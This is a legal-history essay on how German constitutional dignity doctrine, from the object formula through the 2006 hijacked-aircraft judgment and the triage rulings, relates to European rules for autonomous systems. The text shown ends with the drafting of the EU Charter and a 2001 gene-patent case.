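# How German constitutional dignity doctrine shaped European rules for autonomous systems

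## The German dignity guarantee and how courts applied it before 2006

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, makes human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court, which reviews laws against the Basic Law and can void them, reads this as a limit that no competing interest can outweigh. Similar limits have since appeared in rules for machines. A federal ethics commission drew on dignity for automated driving in 2017, and a Data Ethics Commission did so for algorithms in general in 2019. European Union law now forbids automated vehicles from weighting lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI practices. It takes evidence to establish how much of this European law came from the German doctrine, what was lost along the way, and where the two only developed in parallel, and the answers may differ from one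 step to the next. The history also bears on the practical choice of whether prohibitions grounded in dignity could replace regulation that scales with risk or can only work within it.

### What the constitution guarantees

In English translation, the *Basic Law* opens its catalogue of basic rights with the sentence "Human dignity shall be inviolable", though the German adjective, *unantastbar*, is closer to "untouchable". The next sentence, "To respect and protect it shall be the duty of all state authority", creates two duties. To respect dignity, legislators and officials must themselves refrain from certain treatment. To protect it, they must act when someone else threatens it, but they have more discretion. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), on shooting down hijacked aircraft, leaves the choice of protective means largely to the authorities. The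 distinction matters for technology because carmakers and software firms are private parties, and the state's main duty to people whom a private party endangers is to protect them.

Parliament can change most of the Basic Law by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, bars any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1 or those in Article 20, which covers democracy, the federal order and the rule of law. This gives the Court the unusual task of testing constitutional amendments against the constitution itself, which it did in dignity cases in 1970 and 2004.

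Most other rights in the Basic Law can be restricted, and a test called proportionality decides how far. The Federal Constitutional Court gives a short definition in the reasons under its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983). A measure that restricts a right must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that no milder means would work as well. The burden on the individual must also not be out of proportion to the importance of the matter. Under this last requirement, the more important the aim, the heavier the burden the state may impose.

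German doctrine does not apply the proportionality test to dignity, for two reasons. First, Article 2 lets a statute restrict the rights to life and liberty, but Article 1(1) contains no such permission, so there is no permitted restriction for a court to test. Second, if dignity could be weighed against other interests, the guarantee would least protect the suspects the public feared most. In a case on bugging homes, summarised in *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004), the Federal Constitutional Court observed that there will always be crimes so grave that some people think the public interest in prosecution outweighs a suspect's dignity. It held that Articles 1(1) and 79(3) bar the state from making that assessment.

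Lecture notes from the University of Bonn identify a problem with this exemption. A court can define an ordinary right broadly and then ask whether a restriction on it is justified. It cannot take that second step with dignity, because most German lawyers equate any interference with a violation. The court therefore has to exclude tolerable burdens when it defines what dignity covers. If the definition is too broad, prisons and tax audits become unconstitutional. If it is too narrow, the absolute guarantee protects people against almost nothing. Nearly every German argument about dignity is about how broadly to define it, even when it appears to be about something else.

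### The object formula

The Court's definition goes back to Immanuel Kant. In 1785 Kant argued that one must treat humanity, in oneself and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. He held that things have a price and can be exchanged for an equivalent, whereas persons have dignity, which has no equivalent.

Günter Dürig, a professor of public law, made this into a legal test in the late 1950s, in what became the standard commentary on the Basic Law. Under the test, which German lawyers call the object formula, the state violates dignity when it degrades a concrete human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The formula identifies violations without defining what dignity consists of. Much of its appeal was that a Catholic, a Kantian and a socialist could all apply it without first agreeing on human nature. The phrase "a replaceable quantity" also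 bears on the weighing of human lives against one another, a problem the early cases did not raise.

Taken literally, though, the formula forbids too much. It would rule out subpoenaing a witness to reach a verdict or quarantining a person to protect other people's health, because both use a person as a means. The Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem in its eavesdropping judgment of 15 December 1970 (BVerfGE 30, 1). Parliament had amended Article 10, which protects the secrecy of post and telecommunications. The amendment allowed the authorities to intercept mail and calls to protect the constitutional order without telling the person concerned, and it allowed a body appointed by parliament to review the interception in place of the courts. The state of Hesse challenged the amendment, as did a group of judges and lawyers from Mannheim. The judgment lists an expert opinion by Dürig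 himself among the papers in Hesse's application.

The majority answered that people are often objects of social development and of the law they have to obey, so being an object is not enough to violate dignity. The treatment must also call into question, in principle, the person's quality as a subject, or arbitrarily disregard dignity in the particular case. A subject here is someone with standing of their own, who has a will and can hold rights against the state. The majority concluded that secret interception to protect the constitutional order did not meet this test, as long as the amendment was read to require notifying the person once notice could no longer defeat the purpose of the interception.

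Three of the eight judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), dissented and held the amendment void under Article 79(3), the eternity clause. They objected in particular that the majority had upheld it by reading it more mildly than it was written. They argued that the wording plainly allowed parliament to rule out notice, and that a court testing an amendment against the eternity clause must take the text as it stands. Criticism of the majority has continued. The essay *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) argues that describing people as objects of the law misunderstands the whole dignity principle, because a person is always a subject of law, and law exists to make that person's freedom real.

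The 1970 wording gave the formula a threshold it needed, but an official with respectable motives could still argue that nothing "arbitrary" had happened. The Court later dropped the arbitrariness requirement. In its 2004 judgment, it asked whether the type of measure calls a person's quality as a subject into question. It added that such a measure is impermissible even when it serves effective criminal justice and the discovery of the truth, so good intentions are no defence.

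### Four cases

The earliest of the leading cases applying the guarantee arose from a "microcensus" that the state ran in the early 1960s, a sample survey with compulsory answers. A woman in Bavaria refused to answer any of its 60 questions, and the district office fined her 100 marks. The local court referred the questions about holidays to the Federal Constitutional Court. These covered who in the household had gone away for five days or more, where they had gone, how they had travelled and what sort of lodging they had stayed in. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnote to the Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) begins by barring the state from compulsorily registering and cataloguing someone's whole personality, even in anonymous statistics, because that would treat a person as a thing open to inventory in every respect.

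She still lost. The Court reasoned that holidays take place in the outside world, and that anyone willing to go to much more trouble could have found out the same facts without asking her. The survey was also anonymous, and officials who broke confidence faced criminal penalties. The Court turned to proportionality only after it had settled the dignity question, and it considered quite different factors there: the value of tourism data for economic policy, and the damage that even a few refusals could do to a sample. The federal interior minister had urged the Court to weigh the public interest in the data against a minimal intrusion into private life. The Court kept that kind of weighing out of the dignity question and confined it to the proportionality analysis.

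The life imprisonment case of 1977 concerned a Berlin police officer accused of a killing. According to the regional court in Verden, he dealt in drugs and had shot a 22-year-old addict in the head three times from half a metre away because the man was threatening to report him. The officer denied it. German law made life imprisonment mandatory for such a killing. The Verden court doubted that a life sentence was compatible with dignity and referred the question.

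The expert evidence on the effects of life imprisonment conflicted. A forensic psychiatrist who had examined more than 100 prisoners, on average after 19 or 20 years inside, thought that their personalities were typically unharmed. The director of a Hamburg prison described such prisoners as hopeless and helpless, with resignation setting in after five to seven years. The Court declined to decide between them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977) uphold life imprisonment on the condition that prisoners have a real chance of regaining their liberty. In practice that chance existed, since state governments had pardoned 702 such prisoners by the end of 1975, and the average time served was about 20 years. But pardons were discretionary, often came without reasons, and could not be reviewed by any court. The Court therefore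 required parliament to set the conditions and procedure for release by statute. Parliament did so in 1981, with a review after fifteen years.

The Court also held that a prisoner who remains dangerous may be kept in prison until death without any violation of dignity. Although the guarantee admits no exceptions, the Court said that judgments about what dignity requires rest on current knowledge and are not valid for all time.

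In 1983 the Court considered another census, this time of the whole population and in an age of computers. Again it found that the questions themselves did not violate dignity. The answers could not yield a personality profile, although the Court indicated that it would judge differently if authorities could link them to other files, for instance through a single identification number for each citizen. The complainants won on another ground. The Court held that everyone has, in principle, the authority to decide on the disclosure and use of their own data, which it called the right to informational self-determination. It struck down the rules that let municipalities correct their residence registers from census forms and let other authorities receive individual records with little more than the name removed, because those rules mixed statistics with administration and citizens could not tell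 how their answers would be used.

Informational self-determination is distinct from dignity itself, though a good deal of loose writing about German data protection confuses the two. The Federal Constitutional Court built the right from Article 2(1), the free development of personality, read together with Article 1(1). Dignity helps explain why the right exists and informs its reading, but the right is not absolute. In the 1983 census case, the Court said that individuals must accept restrictions in the overriding public interest, provided a clear statute authorises them and they are proportionate. The Court's *Selected decisions*, a list of leading cases in English, places the census judgment under the general right of personality, and the life imprisonment and home surveillance judgments under human dignity. The Court disclaims any meaning in the arrangement, but it fits the reasoning.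 A later European rule that invokes dignity and then allows exceptions in the public interest therefore resembles the 1983 right more than it does Article 1(1).

In the home surveillance case, the Court applied both kinds of protection in a single judgment. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, to let the police bug homes when investigating particularly serious crimes, normally with a warrant from three judges. DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004) reported that three politicians from the liberal FDP, which had been in government when the law passed, brought the complaint. The Court upheld the amendment, with two judges dissenting, but found much of the implementing legislation unconstitutional and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix it.

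The Court distinguished a core of private life, where the police may not listen whatever the crime, from the rest, where they may listen if the surveillance is proportionate. The core covers a person's feelings, intimate reflections and sexuality, and the confidential conversations in which people express them. Most of the judgment explains how officers must predict, before listening, whether a conversation will fall within the core, based on where it takes place and who is present. A conversation in business premises is probably about business. A conversation at home with a spouse or close friend is presumed to belong to the core unless there are specific signs that it will be about crimes. If officers start listening and the conversation turns out to belong to the core, they must stop and destroy the recording, and nobody may use what it contains.

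This is probably the most instructive of the early cases for anyone thinking about machines. The prohibition is absolute, but people have to apply it in advance and under uncertainty, so it comes with presumptions, duties to break off surveillance, and an independent body to check what investigators may use. The Federal Constitutional Court even tolerated some risk of hearing protected conversations if the safeguards ensured that a mistake had no further consequences. The prohibition covers only part of the surveillance power, and the rest is subject to an ordinary weighing of interests.

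### The dispute over Herdegen's commentary

Dürig's text remained the entry on Article 1(1) in the leading commentary for more than forty years, until one by Matthias Herdegen, a professor of public law in Bonn, replaced it in 2003. Herdegen kept the rule that nothing can justify a violation of dignity once a court has found one, but he made the test for finding a violation more flexible. He argued that dignity has a core, where the type of treatment alone determines whether there is a violation, and a wider zone around it, where a court has to consider the whole situation, including the state's purpose. He allowed that in an individual case threatening or inflicting physical harm might not violate a person's dignity if the aim was to save a life.

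Readers knew this referred to a case from the year before, in which a senior Frankfurt police officer had ordered subordinates to threaten a kidnapper with pain to find an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead.

Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, replied in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in September 2003 under the headline "Human dignity was inviolable," which put Article 1 into the past tense. He objected to more than the torture example. Dürig had understood Article 1(1) as adopting into law a moral value that existed before the constitution and bound its interpreters. Herdegen, as Böckenförde read him, treated it as one more legal norm, whose meaning interpreters could develop like that of any other. Böckenförde argued that this made the degree of protection depend on who was interpreting the article.

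Embryo research was part of the same dispute. The textbook *Staatsrecht II* lists an article by Böckenförde from that year among the writings that treat the embryo as fully human from the start. It also reports a general argument for this position, that human beings are securely protected only if their protection does not depend on having particular characteristics.

The case law supported Herdegen more than the outrage suggested, because the Federal Constitutional Court does consider context when it decides whether dignity is at stake. In 1977 the danger a prisoner posed to others affected whether the Court treated lifelong detention as a violation. In 2004, a few months after the exchange, the Court said that whether something belongs to the core of private life depends partly on how far it affects other people or the common good, so a conversation about a crime already committed falls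 outside that core. When the Court considers other people's interests in defining what dignity protects, this can closely resemble weighing dignity against those interests.

But the 2004 judgment also contains the best answer to Herdegen. A conversation can fall outside the protected core because of what is said in it, but not because the offence under investigation is grave. A murderer's private grief has the same protection as a burglar's, however badly the police want to hear it. So the Court considers other people's interests when deciding what kind of act it has before it, but does not reduce the affected person's claim because the benefit to others is large. Allowing a threat in order to save a life, as Herdegen would, requires that reduction. It is hard to see how one could allow it for one rescued child without eventually having to ask what a hundred lives would permit. Herdegen and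 Böckenförde both took dignity to bind the state and disagreed only about how to determine its limits, so their dispute is separate from the objection of philosophers who think the concept is empty.

### Risk-based regulation, and what would count as influence

Risk-based regulation imposes duties that grow with the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could cause. A program that sorts holiday photographs might face no duties, while one that screens X-rays for tumours might need testing, documentation and a doctor's supervision before anyone may sell it. Because likelihood and severity are matters of degree, a developer can usually reduce the risk, such as by adding safeguards or restricting who uses the product, and society can accept the remaining risk in return for the benefits. This reasoning has much in common with proportionality. By contrast, a dignity-based prohibition does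 not allow this trade-off. If a practice denies people's standing as subjects, neither a lower error rate nor a larger benefit makes it lawful. The two approaches can still reach the same result, since a regulator may ban a practice solely because its risks are too high, and it is not always clear from a ban's text which kind of reasoning produced it.

That makes influence hard to establish. Three kinds of evidence can help, though none is conclusive alone. Matching wording is the weakest. Kant and the human rights texts of the 1940s are available to everyone, and the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with a dignity clause very close to the German one, so a Brussels official can write German-sounding sentences without having read a German judgment. Shared people or institutions are better evidence, but they show only that an idea could have been passed on. For example, a lawyer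 who sat on a German commission and then on a European expert group could have carried an idea from one to the other. The strongest evidence is a recital, explanatory memorandum or negotiating document in which the drafters say where a rule came from, although drafters also cite respected authorities for decisions they reached on other grounds.

Hardly anyone doubts that the Court drew on Dürig, so his influence is a fair test of the method. The Court's wording closely matches his. Josef Wintrich, whose writings on basic rights resembled Dürig's, was president of the Court in the 1950s. The German text of the Federal Constitutional Court's microcensus order, *Mikrozensus* (1969), cites both men by name, but for the idea that each person needs an inner space into which to withdraw. For the sentence about making a person a mere object of the state, the order cites only two of the Court's own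 earlier decisions.

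## The 2006 judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre while a police helicopter and two air force jets shadowed the plane. After about half an hour it became clear that the hijacker was confused and acting alone. He made his call, landed at the airport and did not resist arrest.

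The incident came sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Together, the two events prompted parliament to pass the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) of the act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on that provision became the main German authority on whether the state may kill some innocent people to save others.

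### The provision and the people who challenged it

The Act required the armed forces to first observe a suspect aircraft and try to warn and reroute it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to use weapons or fire warning shots. As a last resort, Section 14(3) allowed them to fire on the aircraft, but only if the circumstances made it necessary to assume that someone meant to use it to kill people, and if firing on it was the only way to avert the danger. The defence minister, or a deputy from the cabinet, had to give the order personally. According to Ekkehart Reimer's (2006) case note on the ruling, *Die Schwäche des Rechtsstaats ist seine Stärke*, the legislative materials made clear that the power also covered people who had done nothing to cause the danger, namely passengers and crew.

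Federal President Horst Köhler signed the law despite doubts about its constitutionality. Six people then challenged section 14(3) directly. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), lists them as four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain. They included Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice president of the Bundestag. Nobody had yet used the power, but the complainants flew often, and the Court thought it unreasonable to make them wait until they were the victims of an order to fire.

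### Why the passengers' dignity decided the case

In its judgment of 15 February 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court read the right to life together with Article 1(1) and applied the object formula. Article 2 on its own might have led instead to a proportionality test, weighing the lives on the plane against those on the ground, because a statute may restrict the right to life. Reimer reports that many observers expected such a test.

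The Court reasoned from the situation of the passengers and crew, who can no longer control what happens to them and whom the hijackers have already made into objects. If the state shoots the aircraft down, it also treats them as objects, in an operation to rescue other people. They cannot escape or influence the decision, and they will almost certainly die. The state disposes of their lives unilaterally, although as victims they are themselves entitled to its protection. The Court held that this denies them the value that every human being has in their own right.

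The Court also described the killing as a means of saving others, which is imprecise. The passengers' deaths save nobody on the ground, since the shot would work just as well if the cabin were empty. The state therefore does not use the passengers as a surgeon would use a patient killed for their organs. The Court's reasoning about disposal fits the facts better: an official decides that these particular people will die now so that others may live. This reading also covers more cases than the word "means" does, including that of someone who merely happens to be in the path of a rescue.

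The Court also heard evidence about what anyone could know in time. Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, said that interceptors can approach a suspect aircraft only to a limited extent, so people can generally only speculate about the hijackers' motives until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that information has to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground through error-prone channels, while the situation on board can change within seconds. In his 2006 commentary *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, Oliver Lepsius thought that this evidence did much to persuade the judges. He also calculated that if the alarm takes fifteen minutes and the jets take another fifteen to arrive, half an hour has passed, and a plane can cross Germany in an hour.

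The Court's wording suggests that this uncertainty makes the violation worse, but that the violation would exist without it. The Court found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless position, "especially" when the facts are so unclear. On this reading, better sensors and communications would not make the same order lawful.

### Five defences

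Supporters of the provision had offered several ways around this result. One argument, which Reimer traces to the legal scholar Hochhuth, was that people who board a plane presumably consent to being shot down if hijackers turn it into a weapon. The Court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". That is a good answer to a claim about what travellers actually think, but less clearly an answer to a hypothetical version, in which people who do not know whether they will be in the plane or the tower choose the rule under which fewer of them would die. Reimer came close to this version when he observed that the law might deter hijackers and so protect air passengers too, before any danger arose, but the Court did not address it.

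The Court also rejected the defence that the passengers are doomed anyway. It held that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It added that people on the ground usually cannot establish that the passengers are doomed, since they do not know what is happening on board or whether a rescue is still possible.

Epping, another legal scholar, had suggested to the Bundestag's interior committee that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The Court reacted more sharply to this argument than to anything else in the case, because it meant openly describing human beings as parts of a thing.

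Some lawyers also argued that citizens owe the community their lives in an extreme emergency. The Court left open whether such a duty exists, because it would concern attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, whereas Section 14(3) dealt with grave accidents. The law's explanatory memorandum expected these to be caused by criminals without political aims and mentally unstable people as well as by terrorists, and even a politically motivated crash would not threaten the existence of the Federal Republic.

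The last and most serious defence of the Act was that the state has a duty to protect the people in the target area, and shooting down the aircraft may be the only way to do it. Otto Schily, interior minister when the Act passed, and his legal advisers had relied on this argument. The Court accepted that the duty exists and that sometimes only one measure can effectively fulfil it. But it held that the state may use only means that the constitution allows, and that it cannot fulfil its duty to protect one group by killing another group to whom it owes the same duty.

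### Attackers, empty aircraft and federal powers

None of this applies to an unmanned aircraft, because nobody is on board whose dignity the shot could violate. The Court reached the same conclusion where only the attackers are on board. They have dignity too, but the Court reasoned that the state takes them seriously as subjects when it holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do. They set the events in motion and can stop them by turning away or landing. Even if the state mistakes their intentions, the mistake falls within their responsibility, because they can easily respond to a warning shot by cooperating.

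Where dignity did not rule out shooting, the Court applied the ordinary proportionality test. It found that saving lives is a weighty enough aim, that shooting may work in some situations, that no milder means would be equally effective, and that the attackers' own conduct reduces the weight of the interference with their right to life. Reimer pointed out that this does weigh life against life, and that the equal worth of every life does not settle the result. In his view, it is enough that the harm is not out of proportion to the benefit. The Court's bar on weighing lives therefore covers only the lives of people who bear no responsibility for the danger.

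The provision was still void for empty aircraft and aircraft carrying only attackers, because the federation had no power to enact it. Policing is a matter for the states. Article 35 of the Basic Law lets the armed forces help them with natural disasters and grave accidents, but in 2006 the Court read it as excluding the use of specifically military weapons, since the police forces being helped do not have them. If an emergency affects more than one state, Article 35 also requires a decision by the whole cabinet. The Act let the defence minister decide, in consultation with the interior minister, whenever the cabinet could not act in time, which would nearly always be the case in a hijacking.

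Lepsius remarked that the Court could have stopped at this point, and that by going on to dignity it decided more than it had to and bowed to public expectations. He also recognised a practical reason for going on. If the Court had ruled on powers alone, Parliament would probably have amended the constitution to add the missing power and then passed the same provision again. The states and the CDU/CSU group in the Bundestag had already submitted draft amendments for that purpose. The ruling on dignity prevented this, because the eternity clause forbids amending the constitution to permit a violation of dignity.

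The Court decided only that parliament may not authorise such a shot in advance and thereby classify it as lawful. It left open the supposed duty of sacrifice and also the criminal liability of a minister who gave the order anyway or a pilot who carried it out. Lepsius read this to mean that anyone who makes such a decision must do so without the law's backing. *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, went further. It argued that officials do have a power to act in such dire circumstances, derived from the duty to protect, but that a statute should not normalise it and officials should have to face their own conscience and the consequences. This is an attractive account of why advance authorisation is worse than a desperate decision on the day, but it is hard to reconcile with the judgment, which rejected the duty to protect as a basis for the shot.

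The distinction between the rule and the decision made on the day mattered again for automated vehicles, because someone has to program their behaviour in advance.

### The people on the ground

German constitutional lawyers were divided over the ruling. Josef Isensee, one of the most prominent of them, wrote the harshest criticism. He argued that the judgment is a capitulation, although it looks like a triumph for the absolute protection of dignity, because the Court considers only the dignity of the people in the plane and ignores that of the people the plane is about to hit. In his view, the judgment in effect guarantees the hijackers safe passage and forces a state whose primary purpose is its citizens' security to stand idle and disclaim responsibility. Isensee also defended the argument that the passengers are part of the weapon. He reasoned that the danger is just as real even though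 criminal force has made them part of it against their will.

Lepsius, who is sometimes counted among the critics, agreed with the Court on this point. He welcomed how little room the judgment gave to duties of protection, a doctrine he disliked because it lets lawyers turn their own policy preferences into constitutional commands. He criticized older case law for tying dignity closely to life. He thought the Court was now quietly separating the two again, so that the violation lay in how the state treated the passengers, not in their deaths. The attackers' case supports this reading, since the state can kill them without violating their dignity, but the judgment's text fits it less well because it still calls human life the vital basis of dignity.

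Reimer gave the fullest reply to the argument about people on the ground. Before the 2006 judgment, the scholar Robbers had told the interior committee that where life stands against life, the government may decide as it thinks expedient. He had in mind the case of Hanns Martin Schleyer, the employers' leader whom the Red Army Faction kidnapped in 1977. In that case, the Court refused to order the government to release prisoners in exchange for him. Reimer saw two differences. First, the kidnappers were trying to extort a decision, and the Schleyer ruling protected the government's freedom to refuse. Second, whichever way the government decided, only terrorists would kill anyone, while under section 14(3) the state would do the killing.

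From this he drew the general rule that, when the same right is at stake on both sides, a person's right not to be killed by the state outranks another person's claim to the state's protection. He based this partly on the text of Article 1, whose first sentence is more categorical than the one that mentions protection. He also argued that a prohibition on killing specifies exactly what officials must do, whereas a duty to protect always leaves someone to choose the means. He added that if the right not to be killed ranks first, an evenly balanced case would be decided the same way without any appeal to dignity.

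Real cases are seldom evenly balanced. There are usually more people on the ground than in the plane, which favours shooting it down. But the passengers are already identifiable individuals facing near-certain death, whereas nobody can yet say who on the ground would die. Possibly nobody would, as not every plane hijacked on 11 September reached its target.

The Court's position is coherent if one accepts that killing is worse than failing to save. It also leaves the state more to do than Isensee's picture of Pilate suggests. In Frankfurt, for example, the authorities cleared the streets and the towers and kept talking to the hijacker. But if both the plane and the tower are full and nothing else has worked, the people in the tower die because of a rule that protects the people on the plane. The reply that the state may use only lawful means explains why the rule holds even then, but it does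 not remove the harm to the people in the tower. The judgment contains no argument that would persuade someone who thinks the number of lives must eventually count.

### The Moscow theatre siege

The European Court of Human Rights later considered a rescue that killed some of the people it was meant to save. On 23 October 2002 Chechen separatists took about 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and rigged the building with explosives. On the third morning Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation and stormed the building once it had taken effect. About 125 hostages died. Survivors and relatives took Russia to the court, which sits in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union. They argued, among other things, that the gas was a lethal weapon which the state had used indiscriminately against terrorists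 and hostages.

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, decided on 20 December 2011, the European Court of Human Rights cited the German judgment of 2006 when it considered that argument, which it called the applicants' main one. The Court distinguished the German case because the hostages were not in the same desperate situation as the passengers of a hijacked plane. The gas was dangerous, but the security forces did not intend it to kill, and it left the hostages "a high chance of survival" that depended on how well the rescue went. According to the Court's *Information Note on the Court's case-law* (2011), the judges unanimously found that the use of the gas did not violate the right to life. They found violations in the poor preparation of the rescue and the failure to investigate it effectively.

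The European judges had clearly read the German judgment, which is better evidence of contact between the two courts than similar wording would be, but they did not adopt its reasoning. They mention dignity only when describing the German court's holding. They applied their own test of whether the force was absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate, and relaxed even that for the military decisions because the authorities had little time and little control. They called the forced intervention the "lesser evil", a description that the German reasoning about innocent passengers does not allow.

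The two courts might still reach the same outcomes. The Russian forces used the gas partly to help the people it endangered, and most of them survived, whereas shooting down an airliner does nothing to help its passengers. A German court could probably have accepted the gas for that reason, without treating the chance of survival as a sliding scale. The Strasbourg court did not have to decide whether a state may shoot down a hijacked plane.

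### Who gets the ventilator

The pandemic raised the problem again in the form of triage, in which doctors must choose whom to treat when intensive care beds run short. In 2020 nine people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to stop doctors from putting them last. Doctors were relying on recommendations by professional associations, which had no legal force and listed frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor prognosis.

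In its order of 16 December 2021, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the admissible complaints. It held that parliament had violated Article 3(3), which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and had to act as soon as possible. The Court thus enforced a duty of protection against parliament, although Lepsius had predicted in 2006 that such duties were heading for their "jurisprudential death". It left parliament free to choose among substantive criteria, procedures such as a second doctor's opinion, and better training.

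The Court also said that doctors may consider a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, because this does not involve judging what a life is worth. They may not consider long-term life expectancy, since that would regularly give disabled people lower priority and would aim at maximising years of life instead of saving patients. Citing the aircraft judgment, the Court added that dignity forbids any weighing of life against life but does not stop parliament from setting criteria for scarce treatment. The ban on any weighing is broader than the 2006 ruling, in which the Court had weighed the lives of hijackers. A hospital that gives the bed to the patient likelier to survive will, over many patients, save more people. The number of people saved can therefore matter indirectly when the state distributes help, although it could not justify firing on the passengers.

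In December 2022 parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section made current, short-term probability of survival the only criterion and excluded disability, age and frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree. The section also banned ex post triage, in which doctors withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another.

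Medical staff challenged the section, and in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the Court declared it void. Triage rules interfere with doctors' occupational freedom, and the federation had no power to enact these. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Court had also found a lack of federal power in 2006, but this time it did not go on to examine the content of the rules. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticized the Court for telling the federal legislature that it was failing in its duty, then ruling four years later that it had no power to act.

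The duty to protect disabled patients still applies and now falls mainly on the sixteen states. Two days after the Federal Constitutional Court published its triage decision, the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) to agree on uniform rules immediately. The Berlin government promised in a written answer to the city's parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin) to work with the other states towards a new rule.

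The Court has therefore not yet decided the question closest to the aircraft case, which is whether dignity requires or merely allows a ban on taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it so that a patient with better prospects can have it. Choosing between two new arrivals for one free bed means failing to save someone, but taking away a ventilator in use looks much more like disposing of an identified person's life for someone else's benefit. One objection to the ban, published on Verfassungsblog in January 2024, is that it makes all the other triage rules practically irrelevant, presumably because a full ward seldom has a free bed to allocate.

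## Human dignity in European Union law before the AI rules

The rulings on hijacked aircraft and intensive care beds bind only German authorities. Rules for vehicles and software sold across Europe come mainly from the European Union, which has its own guarantee of dignity in Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." This wording closely resembles the Basic Law's, and the surviving drafting papers help show where it came from.

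### How the Charter got its first article

In 1999 the governments of the fifteen member states set up a body called the Convention to write the Charter. Most of its 62 members sat in national parliaments or the European Parliament. According to CVCE's *Roman Herzog*, the Convention elected Herzog chairman on 17 December 1999. *European Charter of Fundamental Rights Is Approved for Presentation* (2000) noted that he was a former president of both the Federal Republic and the Federal Constitutional Court. He was also a direct personal link between the German doctrine and the Charter, because he co-edited the commentary in which Dürig had published the object formula.

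The drafting papers make that link look less important. In the spring of 2000 the draft article required only that dignity be respected and protected, and added a sentence on equality before the law. It did not call dignity "inviolable". The Convention Praesidium's *Draft Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2000), dated 25 May, collects the amendments that members then submitted. Those who wanted to add the word included two members of the European Parliament, Andrew Duff from Britain and Johannes Voggenhuber from Austria, and several Italians. One of the Italians, Piero Melograni, argued that it would strengthen the article and appeared frequently in national constitutions.

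The Germans who proposed changes to the article did not try to change its sentence on dignity. Sylvia-Yvonne Kaufmann wanted to add a right to develop one's personality freely, which resembles Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, and two others wanted a different German word for "law". Herzog's contribution on Articles 1 to 7 followed on 15 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2000). He may have helped get the word into the final text, but others had already proposed it.

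Members also disagreed about whether dignity was a right at all. Lord Goldsmith, who represented the British government, objected that it did not exist as a separate right in the European Convention on Human Rights or in Union law. He feared that judges would derive duties of uncertain scope from it. Álvaro Rodríguez Bereijo, a former president of Spain's Constitutional Court, wanted to call dignity the inviolable foundation of the Union's order, but he did not think anyone could, strictly speaking, sue on it. His court did not treat dignity as an enforceable right, while the other constitutional court whose head sat in the drafting Convention did. By 20 September the Convention's Praesidium had adopted the present wording, with a note calling dignity a fundamental right in itself.

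The official explanations to the Charter, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* reproduces, keep that description and add that dignity is "the real basis of fundamental rights". As a result, according to the explanations, nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and an authority that restricts a right must still respect the dignity that is part of it. The explanations are not law, but courts use them to interpret the Charter. They cite the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, as authorities for Article 1, but do not mention the Basic Law.

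The Agency also lists dignity clauses from more than a dozen other national constitutions. Finland's, which took effect in March 2000 while the Convention was sitting, guarantees "the inviolability of human dignity". German ideas could still have influenced the Convention, including through other countries' constitutions. Portugal and Spain, for example, used the Basic Law as one of their models when they wrote theirs in the 1970s. But the drafters pointed to a shared European and international inheritance.

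The Lisbon Treaty made the Charter binding in December 2009. It also put respect for human dignity first among the founding values in Article 2 of the EU Treaty, whose earlier list of principles had not included it. The legal scholar Neagoe counts dignity in Union law as a value, a right and a general principle of law. The general principle came from the Court of Justice, which had to deal with dignity before the Charter was binding.

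### Patents on human genes

The 2001 judgment that the explanations cite, in case C-377/98, concerned a directive on patents for biotechnological inventions. The directive excluded the human body from patents but allowed them for elements isolated from it, such as a gene sequence, if the inventor disclosed an industrial use. The Netherlands, which had voted against the directive, asked the Court of Justice to annul it. It argued, among other things, that such patents reduce living human matter to a means to an end. This argument is very close to the German object formula, though it came from the Dutch government.

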